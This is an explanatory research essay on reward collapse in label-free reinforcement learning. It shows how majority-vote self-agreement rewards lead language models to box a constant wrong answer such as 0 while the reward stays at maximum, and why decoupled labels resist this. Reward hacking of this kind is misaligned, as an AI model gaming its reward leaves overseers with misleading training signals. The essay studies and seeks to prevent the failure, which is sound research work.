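# Why separating answer generation from the agreement check resists reward collapse in label-free reinforcement learning

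## What is an agreement reward, and what does reward collapse look like?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a rule assigns it a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers use it to improve the reasoning of large language models, usually on questions with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program checks that answer against an answer key, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

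An agreement reward scores responses without an answer key. A response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches other answers to the question. In the simplest version, it must match the answer the model gives most often. Training on such a reward often raises accuracy at first, sometimes nearly as much as training on correct answers does. Many runs then undergo reward collapse, in which accuracy falls, often to near zero, while the reward climbs to its maximum and stays there. The remedy under study, a decoupled check, takes the comparison answer from a reworded question, a copy of the model that updates more slowly, or a separate model, so that the same model no longer supplies both answers to the same question.

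The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each question. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy, consisting of reasoning and an extracted final answer.

### Why do without an answer key?

The most obvious reason to train without labels is cost. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that large-scale labelling becomes impractical as real tasks grow in number and complexity. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) adds that to exceed human performance, a model will have to train on questions that people may not be able to answer, however much is spent on labelling. Answer keys can also contain errors, and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) expects this problem to grow as models become more capable than the people who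 supervise them.

The substitute relies on the fact that the answer a model gives most often over several attempts is right more often than a single attempt. So the trainer samples a group of rollouts for each question, extracts the final answers and uses the most common one as the pseudo-label, which stands in for the true answer. A rollout earns 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. This is a self-agreement reward because the policy's own rollouts on that question determine the label.

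Suppose the question is 17 × 6, and of eight rollouts, five end in 102, two in 112 and one in 96. The pseudo-label is 102, so the five rollouts that match it get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0.

### From a vote to an update

Most of the experiments turn these rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each rollout against the others on the same question. *SelectTTRL* (2026) gives the formula in compact form:

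$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update. In the example, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each rollout ending in 102 gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each of the others gets about −1.29. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to all its tokens, including the reasoning, even though only the final answer determined it. GRPO also limits how far a single step can move the policy, and usually adds a small penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the starting model.

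This calculation is the same whether or not 102 is correct. If five rollouts had ended in 112 and two in 102, the wrong ones would have received an advantage of +0.77 and the correct ones −1.29. If all eight agree, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes no reward signal to the update.

Training can use only some of the rollouts included in the vote. Zuo and colleagues took the vote over 64 rollouts and trained on 32 of them, while Rahman and colleagues took it over 16 and trained on the first 8. Shafayat and colleagues used 32 rollouts for both, but excluded those without a readable answer from the vote.

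*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons a pseudo-label can be wrong. The policy's most probable answer may be wrong, in which case a larger vote only makes that answer more likely to win. Or the winning answer may differ from the policy's most probable answer by chance, in which case another sample could produce a different label.

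Wrong labels do less harm than one might expect, at least early on. Zuo and colleagues measured this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. At the start, the vote found the right answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them also differed from the wrong label, and so correctly received zero reward. This protection is lost once most rollouts share one wrong answer, because most of the rewards are then wrong too.

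Fixed labels can be wrong even more often without making training collapse. Rahman and colleagues took questions with known answers and replaced some of those answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the labels corrupted this way, although Llama models were much less robust. A high rate of wrong labels therefore can't explain collapse by itself.

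Entropy and confidence rewards also need no answer key, but they measure how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are, regardless of the answer. Policies trained on them tend to fail by repeating a few words until they hit the length limit, which also damages their performance on other tasks.

### The boxed zero

Models in these experiments put their final answer in a box using a typesetting command that the grading program searches for. Collapse is easiest to see by comparing the boxed answer with the reasoning above it.

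Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on physics, chemistry and biology questions with a majority-vote reward. Performance improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. They print extracts from two rollouts at step 846. One question asks how to prepare a sucrose solution with a mole fraction of 0.0348 using 100 g of water. The rollout multiplies 0.2 moles by 342 g per mole and correctly gets 68.4 g, but then gives 0 as its boxed final answer. The other question asks for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a resistance of k times its speed. The reasoning correctly reaches τ₀/k, but the boxed answer is again 0. Both rollouts earned the full reward of 1.0 because every rollout in their groups had boxed 0.

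The same zero appears in mathematics. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes its own decoupled checks, shows a response from a model after majority-vote training. The problem defines m/n as the reduced value of 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) and asks for m + n. The response correctly reduces the fraction to 109/33 and writes that m + n = 109 + 33 = 142, which is the right answer, but the next line gives m + n as a boxed 0.

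Three hand-picked responses may not be representative, so the benchmark scores are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base before and after it collapsed in a majority-vote training run on about 14,000 mathematics questions. The first column below gives the model's scores before any reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Untrained (%) | Before collapse (%) | After collapse (%) |
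|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.2 | 73.4 | 2.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.15 | 64.06 | 4.85 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 21.08 | 40.81 | 1.36 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 4.58 | 9.17 | 0.00 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 11.00 | 26.16 | 24.36 |
| CRUX (programming) | 38.88 | 53.00 | 52.75 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 47.23 | 51.06 | 50.19 |

All four mathematics scores fell below 5%. The other three fell by less than two points each and stayed above the untrained model's scores. The collapsed model's LiveCodeBench score was still more than twice the untrained model's. A general loss of ability would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the policy learning to put a wrong but unanimous answer in the box, and note that the programming and multi-subject benchmarks do not rely on extracting a boxed answer. If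 they are right, the failure is in the extracted answer, which is the only part of the response used to compute the reward.

I find no better account of the table, but the evidence for it is indirect.

It comes from one model, and a good programming score does not prove that the mathematical reasoning is still sound in every response. Rescoring the mathematics responses on the last result before the box would test whether it is. If the explanation holds, the 2.8% score greatly overstates how much mathematical ability the model has lost, and a test suite without boxed answers could miss the collapse.

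### What a practitioner would see

The first sign of reward collapse is usually a rapid rise in the reward, which looks like improvement. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the majority-vote reward rose quickly and soon peaked, while the reward in runs with true answers rose gradually. Shafayat and colleagues saw the reward jump at about the point where test accuracy began to fall. The policy's divergence from the starting model, a measure of how much its token probabilities have changed, rose sharply at the same time.

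A high reward can occur with or without reward collapse. Shafayat and colleagues report a run on the 30 AIME 2024 problems in which the reward approached its maximum with no loss of accuracy.

Response length can mislead in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that responses got shorter when training used majority voting and longer when it used true answers. But Zuo and colleagues reported a healthy run in which responses to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from about 2,340 tokens to 624 while accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%.

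Pseudo-label accuracy, the share of questions on which the vote picks the true answer, is much harder to misread. In the majority-vote runs of Zhang and colleagues, it rose briefly and then dropped to almost nothing. Measuring it requires true answers, which the method was meant to do without, but a few may be enough. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of their training set with its labels and used it to choose when to stop training, which kept accuracy on the other test sets close to its best. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set they tried. Early stopping preserves the gains made so far but gives up whatever further training might have added.

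### The first reports

In April 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the test questions themselves, without the answers. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. In a run with a smaller model on AMC problems, the average accuracy of single answers after training exceeded the accuracy of the original model's majority vote by more than 20 points, so the policy had done more than copy its first votes. Zuo and colleagues mention a risk of collapse, but in the failed runs they show, the outputs stayed highly random throughout. They attribute these failures to poor settings, such as the sampling temperature. They also state that majority voting mitigates reward hacking, which means raising a reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure.

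A month later, Shafayat and colleagues described majority voting as a cause of reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. On two of them, training on self-agreement reached the same peak accuracy as training on true answers. On the third, the harder DAPO set of 17,398 problems, the two methods improved at a similar rate until somewhere between steps 400 and 600, when the self-agreement run began to get worse while the other kept improving. Self-agreement training also collapsed on the easier MATH set once it went past two full passes through the data.

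Their collapsed model produced a nearly random string of tokens, followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the question. It is unclear why this output differs from the tidy derivations above the boxed zeros. Both outcomes are compatible with a reward that depends only on the final answer, because such a reward does not directly favor intelligible text before the answer.

The size of the training set may explain why the two groups reached different conclusions. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that a policy with only 30 questions soon settles on one answer to each, after which the rollouts agree, the advantages vanish and learning stops. A large set keeps supplying new questions on which rollouts disagree, which keeps pushing the policy towards a single answer that works for all of them. Training-set size might also explain why Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting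 held up only for a mathematics-specialised model, while the model that collapsed on DAPO was mathematics-specialised too. They used 1,024 training questions, a small fraction of the DAPO set. However, the two studies also differed in model size and training algorithm, so the comparison is only weak evidence, and in October 2026 *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* still described the conditions for successful label-free training as unsettled.

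In June 2025, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* presented a proposition that a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the policy's most likely answer to a question towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

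## Why can a model satisfy its own agreement check without being right?

A self-agreement reward compares a rollout's final answer with the pseudo-label. The policy produces both, and the true answer plays no part in the comparison. Suppose the policy follows a fixed rule that assigns one answer to each question. All its rollouts on a question then agree, so their answer wins the vote and becomes the pseudo-label, and every rollout earns a reward of 1. This holds for any such rule, whether it gives the correct answer, the correct answer plus one, the number of words in the question, or always 0. With 100 questions and ten possible answers to each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible rules, and only one gives the correct answer to every question.

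A policy of limited ability can get less reward for working through problems than for always giving the same answer. If it works through each problem and reaches its own majority answer in five rollouts out of eight on average, its average reward is 0.625. If it boxed 0 every time, its reward would be 1. Scoring against an answer key would normally reverse that ranking, because a constant 0 would then be rewarded only on the few questions whose answer is 0.

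All of this follows from the definition of the reward, but that definition does not determine which of the many fully rewarded rules training will reach. GRPO can only strengthen answers that the policy already samples, so the outcome depends on the initial policy and on how each update changes it.

### Five zeros against three correct answers

A collapsed model answered the fraction problem with a boxed 0, though the correct answer is 142. In a hypothetical earlier training step, five of eight rollouts end in 0 and three end in 142.

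| Rollouts | Reward and advantage, majority vote | Reward and advantage, answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Five ending in 0 | 1, +0.77 | 0, −0.77 |
| Three ending in 142 | 0, −1.29 | 1, +1.29 |

The majority vote makes 0 more likely and the right answer less likely. An answer key would have produced an update of the same size in the opposite direction.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, derive this as a general result. They treat the policy as choosing between the correct answer, with probability $p$, and a single wrong one, and track the log-odds of the correct answer, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If $C$ of $K$ rollouts are correct, one update moves the log-odds by the learning rate times $\sqrt{C(K-C)}/K$. The label determines only whether the log-odds rise or fall. In the example, the square-root term divided by $K$ is $\sqrt{15}/8$, or about 0.48. With a learning rate of 0.1, the wrong label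 lowers the probability of 142 from 37.5% to 36.4%, while the right label would have raised it to 38.6%.

A unanimous group produces no update, so once all eight rollouts answer 0, even an answer key would not help on this question. The policy would have to sample 142 again before any label could reinforce it.

The same arithmetic may explain why a model can still write a correct derivation before a wrong answer. If all eight rollouts contained the same derivation and differed only in the boxed answer, the updates to the derivation would cancel, because the advantages in a group sum to zero, and the whole update would apply to the boxed answer. Real rollouts differ in wording and length, so the updates can cancel only partially. This explanation is an inference.

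### From one update to a settled answer

A vote is a small sample, so an unlikely answer sometimes wins. What matters over many updates is the average push. For a majority-vote reward, Yang and colleagues write it as

$$\dot p = \eta\, p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\operatorname{sign}\!\left(C-\tfrac{K}{2}\right)\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right]$$

where $\dot p$ is the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the average runs over random groups of $K$ rollouts. The sign is positive when the correct answer wins the vote and negative when it loses.

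With three rollouts and a 40% chance $p$ of being right on each, the policy produces two correct answers and one wrong one 28.8% of the time, which raises $p$. It produces one correct answer and two wrong ones 43.2% of the time, which lowers $p$ by the same amount. Unanimous groups leave $p$ unchanged. On average, $p$ therefore falls, and the imbalance grows as it does. At 30%, the two splits occur 18.9% and 44.1% of the time. The proof for larger groups pairs the splits in the same way, matching each group that has $c$ correct answers with one that has $c$ wrong ones.

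It follows that if the correct answer starts with a probability above 1/2, its probability goes to 1, and if it starts below 1/2, its probability goes to 0 (their Proposition 2). Training therefore reinforces whichever answer is already more likely, even if it is wrong. The proof assumes an odd number of independent rollouts and leaves out GRPO's limit on step size and the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

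It also lumps all wrong answers together, which makes the threshold of 1/2 too strict. With many possible answers, a correct answer with a 30% share can win the vote if no single wrong answer is as common. The proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* covers this case because it concerns the most likely answer, however small its share. According to the paper, majority voting in effect trains the policy to maximise the log-probability of its own most likely answer.

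Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, measured how quickly this concentration happens by training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 and tracking the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer. That share rose much faster with majority-vote labels than with true labels. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125, after the share had reached its ceiling. Majority voting raised the model's benchmark score from 7.5% to 22.1%, while true labels raised it to 62.7%. The last figure comes from training on the correct answers to the test questions, so it overstates what better labels would do for general ability, and the difference in how fast agreement rose is more useful evidence.

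### The race between two close answers

These propositions describe what happens on average or when one answer is clearly ahead. When two answers start almost level, the luck of the first few votes can decide between them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate the odds. They say that a question has locked in when one answer reaches a probability of 95%. In the simplest version of their law, the answer that starts second wins with probability

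$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\zeta_0$ is the starting gap, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, $\eta$ is the effective step size, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the combined noise from the votes. $\Phi^{c}(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The formula gives 50% for an exact tie and close to 0% for a wide gap.

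Noise in the votes matters most early in training, because the reward widens any gap that opens between answers, and a single vote barely changes a gap that has already grown. Smaller steps reduce the effect of luck because the policy is updated on more votes before the gap grows much. In one simulated example with eight rollouts per group, the initial runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the same formula, a step a quarter as large would cut this to about 15%. Smaller steps therefore make the initial leader more likely to win, whether or not it is right.

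This version of the law assumes that the policy can adjust each answer separately. In a neural network the answers share parameters, so an update that lowers the probability of a trailing answer also changes the probabilities of the two leading answers, often by different amounts. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover. If the leading answer is closely coupled to the losing answers, its probability falls with theirs, and a runner-up that started slightly behind can become more likely to win. The claim that the most likely answer always wins may therefore not hold in a real network when the lead is narrow.

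They tested the theory on three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each model, they chose 500 multiple-choice questions with ten options from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On 113 of the smaller Qwen model's 500 questions, the leading answer was wrong and the second-place answer was correct, so whether training helped or did harm would depend on which of the two it ended up favoring. Most runs trained on a single question until one letter reached 95%.

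Before training, they measured how the letters were coupled in each model and simulated the race with that coupling held fixed. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. On single-question runs, the forecasts scored between 0.117 and 0.159, depending on the model and the training method. These scores were 0.057 to 0.084 better than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes themselves, although the simulation used no constants fitted to those outcomes. The simple law without spillover did badly and could match the results only with a step size 12 to 40 times the real one.

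On the question sets where training continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 locked-in answers ever changed.

The forecasts were better at ranking questions by risk than at giving exact probabilities, and Hwang and colleagues do not claim the probabilities are well calibrated. A more serious limit is that the models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The theory does not cover long derivations, which can reach the same answer in many ways.

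### When wrong votes cancel

If training on one question did not affect the answers to others, the policy would mostly settle on the right answer where its first majority was right and on a wrong answer where that majority was wrong. Its final accuracy would then be close to that of the first vote. Two results from the previous section contradict this. Zuo and colleagues trained a policy whose single answers ended more than 20 points above its original vote, and collapsed policies end far below theirs, at almost zero. Both the gains and the collapse therefore require training on some questions to change the answers to others.

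*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains the gains by how training on one question affects the others, and this is the best answer to the objection that self-agreement often works. A GRPO step adds up the gradients from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to one set of parameters. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in a Qwen3 model's output on that question, and the other questions accounted for the rest. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

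Wrong labels therefore do damage mainly when their updates point in the same direction. A hundred equal updates in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times the length of one, compared with a hundred times if they all point the same way. The updates from true labels had a direction in common. Those from the majority vote's errors were no more aligned than updates from random rewards, so they largely cancelled in a large batch.

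The clearest test corrupted true rewards in two ways on the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses. One method flipped rewards at random, and the other used a shared rule that marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The last column compares the direction of the resulting update with the true-label update, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. A correction for sampling noise can push the estimate slightly above 1.

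| Reward | Rewards that were wrong (%) | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4 | 1.01 |
| Flips by response length | 20.4 | 0.29 |
| Random flips | 30.8 | 1.04 |
| Flips by response length | 31.4 | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 1.00 |

Systematic errors ruined the direction, while random errors at the same rate left it intact. This may also be why Rahman and colleagues' Qwen models could learn with 70% of their labels replaced by wrong ones, since those wrong answers would have differed from question to question.

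Training also improved answers to problems outside the training set. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

Still, the two kinds of training were not equivalent, despite the agreement at each step. Over 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on the full MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with true labels. In an earlier comparison at step 10, doubling the batch did not close the gap. The gap may be partly because errors cancel less well over time than within a batch. Across the nine steps examined, the accumulated error grew slightly faster than it would have if each step's error had been independent of the last.

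The labels also had to be current. At step 20, the starting model's votes were right on 33% of questions, close to the trained model's 35%. Yet labels from the starting model produced only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for current labels.

The favourable result depends on wrong votes being specific to their questions. The paper expects it to fail where a model has the same misconception about many questions, or where training returns to the same questions until their errors build up. A habit of answering 0 is an extreme case of a shared error, because every question on which 0 wins the vote pushes the policy towards giving 0 as its final answer. The training runs lasted only 26 steps, whereas Rahman and colleagues saw collapse after 500 steps. The paper also does not analyse the later part of the majority-vote run, where the outputs became much more random. The measurements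 explain why label-free training starts well, but they do not cover the stage at which it usually goes wrong.

### Why the same answer to every question?

A model is most likely to start giving a constant answer on hard questions. On an easy question where five of eight rollouts give the right answer, a stray 0 loses the vote and gets an advantage of −1.29. On a hard question, the eight rollouts might contain two zeros and six different other answers. Zero then wins the vote, and each 0 gets an advantage of +1.73 while every other answer gets −0.58, even a correct one. Because the wrong answers are scattered, most of the individual rewards are accurate, as Zuo and colleagues found, but training still pushes the model most strongly toward 0.

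Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, making 0 more likely on the hard questions should make it slightly more likely on the others too. Some of those would then have a majority for 0, and training on them would make 0 more likely still. This account is an inference about large language models, but in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) tested its central step, that reinforcing an answer on some questions makes it more likely on others. The tests used a mathematical model and a small Transformer, the type of neural network on which language models are built.

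Ding's basic model has $N$ questions with the same two possible answers. The log-odds of the first answer to question $i$, written $z_i$, depend on one parameter that belongs to that question and on another that all the questions share. On average they change at the rate

$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

$F(z_i)$ is the average push from the question's own votes, $\langle F\rangle$ is its average over all questions, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect. The first term moves each question towards its own most-voted answer, and it shrinks as $N$ grows because training visits each question less often. The second term moves every question the same way and does not shrink, because every question pushes on the shared parameter.

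If half the questions favour each answer, their updates to the shared parameter cancel. Chance will upset this balance slightly, shifting all the questions towards one answer. With three rollouts per question, a question's update grows with the probability of its leading answer until that probability reaches about 79%. Below that point, the shift increases the updates from questions that already favoured the answer and reduces the updates from the others, so the imbalance grows. Above it, updates shrink as the leading answer becomes more probable, and the imbalance starts to fade.

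The outcome is a race between each question settling on its own answer and the shared push carrying them all to one side. More questions mean slower settling, which gives the shared push longer to grow. Ding derives the number of questions above which it wins:

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^\star/F(a)]}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, $a$ is the starting log-odds of each question's favourite answer, and $F^\star$ is the largest value $F$ can take. The numerator was about 2.6 in simulations. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the threshold is about 500 questions if each favourite starts at 62% and about 4,500 if it starts at 73%. A policy that is less sure of its answers therefore collapses on a smaller training set. Above the threshold, the policy ends up giving every question the same answer and getting full reward.

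This is a more exact version of the conjecture by Shafayat and colleagues that large training sets keep pushing a policy towards one answer. It also fits an experiment Ding cites, where He and colleagues (2026) found that training was stable on up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more.

Ding tested whether the shared direction causes collapse by removing it from the small Transformer. Collapse disappeared entirely, and it returned when Ding restored the direction. Predictions based on measurements of the untrained network ranked the runs by their risk of collapse, but they underestimated how often it happened and were right no more often than predicting collapse for every run. Part of the error arose because the couplings between questions changed during training. The network also had a protective coupling, in which settling one question helps settle others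 on their own answers, and this weakened as the network learned.

Real language models show the same kind of influence between questions, but more weakly. Hwang and colleagues trained models on 448 sets of 2 to 64 multiple-choice questions, with parameters shared across the questions in each set. In the sets of 64, the answer that started ahead won on 68% of questions, compared with 83% without sharing. Questions that settled on an answer early kept pushing the others towards the same letter. The resulting shifts in how often each letter won correlated with the predicted shifts at 0.97.

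None of this explains why the winning answer is 0. In Ding's model, any answer can win, depending on chance or a slight initial preference. Zero may start out more likely than other answers in mathematics and science because it is short and is a possible answer to many questions, but that is a guess.

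## What changes when the policy no longer writes the label?

When the label comes from outside the policy's own rollouts on a question, the policy's majority answer no longer determines the direction of its update. If most of the policy's rollouts end in 0 but another model's vote yields 142, the rollouts ending in 142 earn the reward. The outside label can also be wrong, so separation alone doesn't make the reward accurate.

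### The label supplies only the sign

The derivation behind the update rule of Yang and colleagues shows why. As before, the policy chooses between the correct answer, with probability $p$, and a single wrong one. Let $X_k$ be 1 if rollout $k$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $C$ be the number of correct rollouts among $K$. Let $Z$ be 1 if the label is the correct answer and 0 if it is the wrong one. A rollout earns the reward when $X_k = Z$, so its advantage is

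$$\hat A_k = (2Z-1)\,\frac{X_k - C/K}{\sqrt{C(K-C)}/K}$$

The denominator, the standard deviation of the rewards, is the same for both labels because switching the label turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. The label appears only in the factor $2Z-1$, which is +1 or −1.

To find the change in the log-odds of the correct answer, multiply each advantage by $X_k - p$, the rate at which that rollout's log-probability changes with the log-odds, and average over the group. The terms containing $p$ cancel because the advantages sum to zero. With learning rate $\eta$, what remains is

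$$\Delta \ell = \eta\,(2Z-1)\,\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}$$

The size of the update therefore depends on how the policy's own rollouts split. With eight rollouts, the last factor is 0.50 for an even split, 0.48 for five against three, 0.33 for seven against one, and zero when all eight agree.

Under self-agreement, $Z$ is 1 exactly when more than half the rollouts are correct, so the same rollouts determine both the sign and the size. With an outside label, they no longer determine both. In the earlier example, five of eight rollouts end in 0 and three end in the correct answer, 142. The table shows how different labels affect them, again with a learning rate of 0.1.

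| Label | Advantage of each 0 | Advantage of each 142 | Probability of 142 after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, from the policy's own majority | +0.77 | −1.29 | 36.4% |
| 142, from outside | −0.77 | +1.29 | 38.6% |
| 96, from outside | 0 | 0 | 37.5% (unchanged) |

An outside label of 142 reverses both signs and has the same effect as an answer key. The last row covers a case outside the two-answer model, in which the outside label is wrong and matches none of the rollouts. Every reward is then 0, and the question contributes nothing. This can't happen under self-agreement, because the winning answer always comes from the group.

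This matters most on the hard questions where a constant answer can take hold. In the earlier example, two rollouts answered 0 and the other six all gave different answers, so the policy's own vote gave each zero an advantage of +1.73. If one of the six were 142, an outside label of 142 would give that rollout +2.65 and the other seven, including both zeros, −0.38. A label that matched none of the eight would not change the policy. Only a labeller that also answered 0 would push the policy towards 0 as the vote did.

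### Speed and direction

If an outside label is right with probability $v$, independently of the policy's rollouts, then $2Z-1$ averages $2v-1$ over many updates. On average, the correct answer gains probability if $v$ is above 1/2 and loses it if $v$ is below 1/2, and the policy's own accuracy affects only how fast this happens.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach the same conclusion for any noisy checker that gives a reward of 0 or 1. They define

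$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the chance that a correct answer gets the reward and FPR is the chance that a wrong one does. In their model, accuracy rises towards 1 when $J$ is positive and falls towards 0 when $J$ is negative, and at zero it drifts. A noisier checker with positive $J$ slows learning without changing where it ends. They tested this by corrupting the rewards of Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks, and validation accuracy improved or declined according to the sign of $J$.

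With two possible answers, an outside label gives $J = v-(1-v) = 2v-1$, the same factor as above. For self-agreement, $J$ changes with the policy. With three rollouts, Ding's calculation gives $J = 2p-1$, where $p$ is the policy's chance of being right. At $p = 40\%$, $J$ is −0.2, and if training lowers $p$ to 30%, $J$ falls to −0.4, so the reward becomes more misleading as the policy gets worse. A frozen labeller can't enter this feedback loop because its accuracy doesn't depend on the policy.

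However, if a labeller is right on 80% of questions and its votes are stable, it is right nearly every time on most questions and wrong nearly every time on the rest, so its $J$ is not 0.6 on each question. More training on a question it labels wrongly won't average the error away, since any averaging has to happen across questions.

### A fresh batch is not an outside opinion

Taking the vote from a second batch of answers to the same question doesn't change the expected direction of the update if the same policy generates both batches. When only the first batch is used for training and only the second for the vote, the label is statistically independent of the rollouts it scores. But the majority vote is still right more than half the time only if $p$ is above 1/2, the same threshold as for self-agreement.

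Labeling with a fresh batch can even push the policy further from the correct answer than self-agreement does. With three rollouts per batch and a 40% chance that each is correct, self-agreement lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by an average of 0.068 times the learning rate, compared with 0.100 times for a fresh vote. This happens because a unanimously wrong group produces no update under self-agreement, but a unanimously wrong second batch can still label a first batch that is split.

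Yang and colleagues measured how much disagreement fresh sampling creates on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, before any reinforcement learning. When Qwen2.5-7B answered each problem twice, exactly one of the two answers was right on 19.0% of problems. Neither answer was more likely than the other to be right, and a vote over many rollouts would remove most of this disagreement. When Llama-3.1-8B gave the second answer, the figure was 29.4%. The extra ten points come from differences between the models, which more sampling from one model cannot produce.

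### A unanimous policy stays where it is

Once a policy always answers 0, no label can change it, because a group of identical answers produces no update. Rad and colleagues likewise find in their equations that training cannot create an answer that starts with zero probability.

A policy that has collapsed to answering 0 to every question gets a perfect reward when its own answers supply the label. If a separate labeller that has not collapsed supplies the label, the reward falls to the share of questions that the labeller also answers with 0, which is usually small. Someone watching the reward can therefore detect the collapse without an answer key, although the agreement check cannot repair it.

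Even a small chance of the right answer is enough for the label to affect training again. If the policy still answers 142 one time in a hundred, about 7.7% of eight-rollout groups will contain that answer at least once. A typical such group has one answer of 142 and seven answers of 0. An outside label of 142 gives the correct rollout an advantage of +2.65, while self-agreement gives it −2.65. Training therefore has to use the outside label before the policy stops producing correct rollouts.

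### Which answer rules earn full reward?

The sign argument describes one update. To see where training could settle, we can ask which fixed ways of answering would earn full reward, as the previous section did for self-agreement.

The table uses an example with two questions, each worded in two ways and each with ten possible answers. A rule assigns one answer to each of the four prompts, so there are 10,000 rules, and only one answers all four correctly. The entries are derived by applying each reward's definition to these rules, not measured in experiments, and they assume that the labeller always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

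| Source of the label | Rules that earn full reward | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Same policy, same wording | Any fixed rule | 10,000 |
| Same policy, reworded question | Any rule that gives both wordings of a question the same answer | 100 |
| Slow copy of the policy | Only the copy's present answers; after the copy catches up, any fixed rule | 1 at a given step, 10,000 in the long run |
| Frozen model | Only the frozen model's answers | 1 |
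| Co-trained model | Only the partner's present answers; for the pair, any rule that both follow | 1 at a given step, 10,000 shared rules in the long run |

The second row shows Zhang and colleagues' first method. The policy answers the original question and a reworded version, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. This removes 99% of the rules in the example, because a rule must now treat the two wordings alike. The shared answer can still be wrong, and all ten constant rules are among the 100 that remain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the supervision "remains partially entangled with the policy", because the current policy still produces both labels.

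Their second method uses the slow copy. Its labels are fixed at any given step, like a frozen model's, but the copy is a running average that takes in the policy's weights. Suppose all the policy's samples now give the answer 0, while the copy's majority vote is still 142. Every sample earns a reward of 0, so the reward provides no gradient. If the policy then stays put, the copy drifts towards it until the copy's vote also becomes 0, and the reward rises to 1 although the policy has learned nothing. The penalty for drifting from GRPO's reference model might prevent this, because Zhang and colleagues also use the slow copy as that reference, so the penalty pulls the policy back towards the copy. Whether that pull is strong enough depends on the penalty's weight and on how fast the copy moves.

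In the third method, the slowly updated copy of the policy answers the reworded question. By the same reasoning, one rule earns full reward at a given step, but 100 rules do once the copy has caught up with the policy.

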